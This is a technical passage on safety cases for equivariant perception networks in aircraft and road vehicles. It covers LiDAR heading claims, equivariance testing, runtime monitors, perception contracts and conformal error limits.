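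The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual applications. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of its 2024 roadmap, it wants to begin with low-risk functions and with models that no longer learn in use. Collins Aerospace followed this approach with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company described the network, its ODD, the training data and the test results, then agreed with the FAA on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations. An applicant with an equivariant detector could propose the proof as part of such an agreement. The proof also stays valid when the weights change, but that advantage is lost if the model must stay fixed.

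Road vehicles have their own standards. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, ISO/PAS 8800 with AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 with safety cases for autonomous products. The aviation documents do not show how these standards treat symmetry, robustness or data coverage, so a developer has to check the standards' clauses before using the following fragment.

### A safety-case fragment for vehicle heading

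Suppose a car has a LiDAR on its roof. Its detector sorts the points into a square voxel grid and processes them with group convolution over quarter turns. The developer wants to claim that detection does not depend on the vehicle's heading, but the proof supports only a narrower claim:

*When the vehicle turns on the spot by 90, 180 or 270 degrees on level ground, the detector still reports every object within 50 metres that scored at least 0.6 before the turn, and the centre of each box stays within 0.3 metres of its expected position.*

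The detection threshold is 0.5. The margin between 0.5 and 0.6 and the 0.3-metre tolerance allow for measurement noise, which differs between any two scans. Headings between the quarter turns need a separate claim supported only by tests.

| What has to hold | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The network's output turns with its input | Proof for group convolution; check of every layer for leftover cells, shared biases and equal step sizes | The deployed network has the architecture in the proof |
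| The surrounding software preserves quarter turns | Review of the grid, range limit and duplicate removal; equivariance error measured on the vehicle's own computer | Grid centred on the sensor; range limit circular or square; boxes with a heading |
| The LiDAR data turn with the scene | Turntable tests | Upright mounting; correct calibration; clear view all round |

To measure the equivariance error, the engineer rotates recorded scans in software and runs the detector on them using the vehicle's computer. A quarter turn moves a point from (x, y) to (−y, x), which only swaps two numbers and changes a sign, so the test adds no rounding error. If the network uses integer arithmetic throughout, its outputs should agree to the last bit.

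Such a strict test can expose faults that a tolerance would hide. Suppose the software stores coordinates in whole millimetres and the voxel boundaries lie at multiples of 100 millimetres. About one coordinate in a hundred falls exactly on a boundary. If the software puts such points into the voxel with the larger coordinates, a point at x = 100 goes into the voxel from 100 to 200. After a half turn, the point is at −100 and goes into the voxel from −100 to 0, but the rotated voxel runs from −200 to −100. Voxels 101 millimetres wide, with the sensor at the centre of one, avoid the problem because every boundary falls between two whole millimetres.

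To support the claim in the third row, the engineer must run the turntable comparison described earlier, using a quarter, half or three-quarter turn chosen at random. If the claim holds at all 300 of 300 independently chosen locations, there is 95 percent confidence that it fails in at most about 1 percent of such comparisons. Three turns at each of 100 locations would not count as 300 independent results. The claim about the vehicle is therefore statistical, even though the engineer can prove the part about the network.

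Several events would void the claim until the developer has renewed the evidence:

| Event | What may go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The input grid changes size | A stride skips cells on one side only | Layer check, comparison on the vehicle's computer, recorded turntable scans |
| Someone recompiles the model | The new program rounds the four orientations differently | Comparison on the vehicle's computer, recorded turntable scans |
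| Someone retrains the model | The proof still holds, but the detector reacts differently to noise | Recorded turntable scans, all accuracy tests |
| A workshop replaces or remounts the LiDAR | The sensor tilts or has a different beam pattern | Calibration, new turntable tests |
| The owner fits a roof box | The box hides objects behind the car | New turntable tests, with a smaller area in the claim |

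For a recompiled model, this matches EASA's position as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it. Any change to the computer or software that runs the model requires an analysis of which objectives the applicant must reassess, and an earlier approval does not automatically carry over.

Adding the roof box is an everyday change that can undermine the claim without affecting the network. Suppose the LiDAR is 2 metres above the road, and the top of the box is 20 centimetres lower than the LiDAR and ends 1 metre behind it. The line of sight over the box's rear edge then drops by 20 centimetres per metre. Five metres behind the sensor, the box hides everything less than 1 metre tall, including a small child whom the LiDAR could see 5 metres ahead.

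### What the proof can and cannot replace

If the developer planned to run 1,000 labelled scenes at eight headings each, quarter-turn equivariance would reduce the 8,000 runs to 2,000, with each scene run once at 0 degrees and once at 45 degrees. This saving is minor because rotating recorded scans takes little computing time. The more important benefit is that the proof also covers streets nobody has recorded.

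The safety case still needs separate evidence on missed objects, weather and unfamiliar scenes, and it must also address faults. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data among the conditions that engineers evaluate for approval. Some faults invalidate the heading claim. If dirt covers part of the LiDAR's window, the blocked area turns with the vehicle, so a pedestrian who is visible at one heading may be hidden at another.

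### Why comparing rotated copies does not reveal every mistake

A vehicle can also run a metamorphic test while driving. A monitor runs the network on a rotated copy of the current scan, rotates the output back and compares it with the original output. If the two differ, the vehicle can slow down or rely on another sensor.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use this idea in *Robust Perception through Equivariance* to defend ordinary image networks. They observe that the networks' outputs are largely consistent across flipped, resized and rotated copies of natural images, and that adversarial attacks often destroy this consistency. Their method searches for a small change to the attacked image that restores it. On a network already trained to resist attacks, this raised ImageNet accuracy under a standard attack from 26.5 to 32.2 percent. Accuracy was 30.4 percent under an attack designed to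 get past the defence. On unattacked images, accuracy fell from 51.5 to 49.3 percent.

With an exactly equivariant network, the monitor never raises an alarm, because g⁻¹·f(g·x) equals f(x) for every input x, including an attacked image or a scan from thick fog. The search by Mao and colleagues cannot improve their agreement for the same reason.

The two detectors described earlier each miss 3.3 percent of cars. The ordinary one misses every car at 12 of 360 headings. If those headings are adjacent, rotating the image by 90 degrees always moves a missed car to a heading where the detector works, so the monitor flags every miss. It also raises a false alarm at 12 other headings, where the detector is right on the original image and wrong on the rotated copy. The equivariant detector misses one car in 30 at every heading, and the monitor flags none of these misses. An engineer who chooses an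 equivariant network therefore loses a source of warnings, and should not count the absence of alarms as evidence that the detector is right.

The comparison can still find some computer faults. If the software stores all four rotated versions of each filter and a memory error changes one of them, the outputs generally disagree. If the software instead stores each filter once and rotates it when needed, the same error affects all four orientations equally, and the outputs still agree even if they are all wrong.

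### An independent check for missed objects

To notice an object that the network misses at every heading, a monitor has to work differently from the network. This is the idea of runtime assurance, in which a simple component that engineers can verify supervises a more capable one that they cannot. In Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, the simple component is a classical algorithm that groups nearby LiDAR points into obstacles. Earlier work had proved that it detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least

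kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. With k = 0.02 and b = 0.3 metres, for example, the guarantee covers a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall up to 70 metres away, but a box half a metre tall only up to 10 metres away. These values are invented, but they show how the guarantee limits the vehicle's speed. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it can stop within 10 metres only from speeds below about 11 metres per second, even without any delay.

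In the earlier design, the monitor stopped the vehicle whenever the learned system had missed an obstacle in its way. Bansal and colleagues have the monitor first send its safety limits back to the learned system, which can then plan again. The monitor takes over only if the new plan also violates the limits. They prove that the resulting action is always safe, provided the monitor's checks are correct, a safe action is always available, and the vehicle stays within the conditions the monitor was designed for.

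They also allow the monitor to use some learned outputs, which safety standards normally prohibit. Their main example is lane detection, which does not depend on the obstacle detector's output, so errors in one do not spread to the other. Rotated copies of a scan do not provide this independence, because the same network processes all of them. The monitor's guarantee covers only whether an obstacle is there, not what it is.

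### From detection errors to vehicle control

A safety case also has to show that the remaining detection errors do not lead to a collision. A perception contract connects the two by limiting how far the reported values may be from the truth. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a rule M that assigns to each true state z a set M(z) of permitted outputs. For a set R of safe states and a stated range of environments, it must meet two conditions:

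- **Conformance:** whenever the true state z is in R, the actual output lies in M(z).
- **Correctness:** if z is in R and the controller receives any output in M(z), the next state is also in R.

Suppose a car drives towards a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 6), or about 33.3 metres, to stop. Under the contract, the reported distance is within 0.5 metres of the true distance. A new scan arrives every 0.1 seconds, during which the car travels 2 metres. The controller brakes as soon as the reported distance is 36 metres or less. In the worst case, the true distance is just over 35.5 metres at one scan, the detector reports just over 36, and the controller does not brake. At the next scan, the true distance is just over 33.5 metres, which is still enough to stop.

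This calculation proves correctness, but conformance depends on the detector. Turning the scene does not change an object's distance from the sensor, so an error limit of 0.5 metres at one heading also holds at every other heading in the network's group, as long as the data turn with the scene. If an ordinary detector's error reached 3 metres at some headings, the controller would have to brake from about 38.5 metres or use a different limit for each heading. No braking distance helps if the detector misses the vehicle, so the contract must also cover missed objects.

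Miao and colleagues use contracts while the vehicle is driving. The true state is unknown at that point, so their software computes which states could have produced the detector's output, and the controller plans for the most dangerous one. If the detector reports 40 metres and its errors in fog can reach 3 metres, the controller acts as if the distance were 37 metres.

Miao and colleagues tested this correction on a camera-based cruise control in 45 simulated scenarios that had previously led to safety violations. It prevented the violation in 33 of them, and the corrected drives took only 2.8 percent longer on average. The software had learned the error limits from data, and they suggest it failed in the other 12 because those limits did not cover all the real errors.

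*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) obtains error limits that hold with a stated probability. Conformal prediction takes one of the largest previously measured errors as the limit for the next measurement. Reachability analysis then uses these limits to calculate every state the vehicle could enter and checks whether any is unsafe. Because errors vary with the vehicle's state, Geng and colleagues calculate separate limits for different regions of states. In tests on a simulated car with a camera and a one-tenth-scale racing car with a LiDAR, this gave much smaller sets of reachable states than limits that varied only with time.

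Setting a separate limit for each range of headings requires more data, but equivariance could reduce the amount. A 99 percent limit needs at least 99 measured errors, so 12 regions of 30 degrees need at least 1,188. If the detector is equivariant to quarter turns and the mix of scenes is the same at every heading, only three regions remain and 297 measurements are enough. With equivariance to every turn, 99 are enough. These numbers apply to a single scan. For a manoeuvre of 50 scans, the simplest method divides the total failure probability equally among the scans, so a 99 percent limit for the whole manoeuvre needs at least 4,999 recorded runs in each region. Geng and colleagues designed their method partly to avoid such strict limits on each scan.

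Combining headings in this way is valid only if the sensor's errors do not depend on heading. Geng and colleagues point out that LiDAR beams may be reflected when the sensor is at particular orientations to its surroundings. If turntable tests show this effect, the contract needs separate limits for those headings, even if the network is exactly equivariant.
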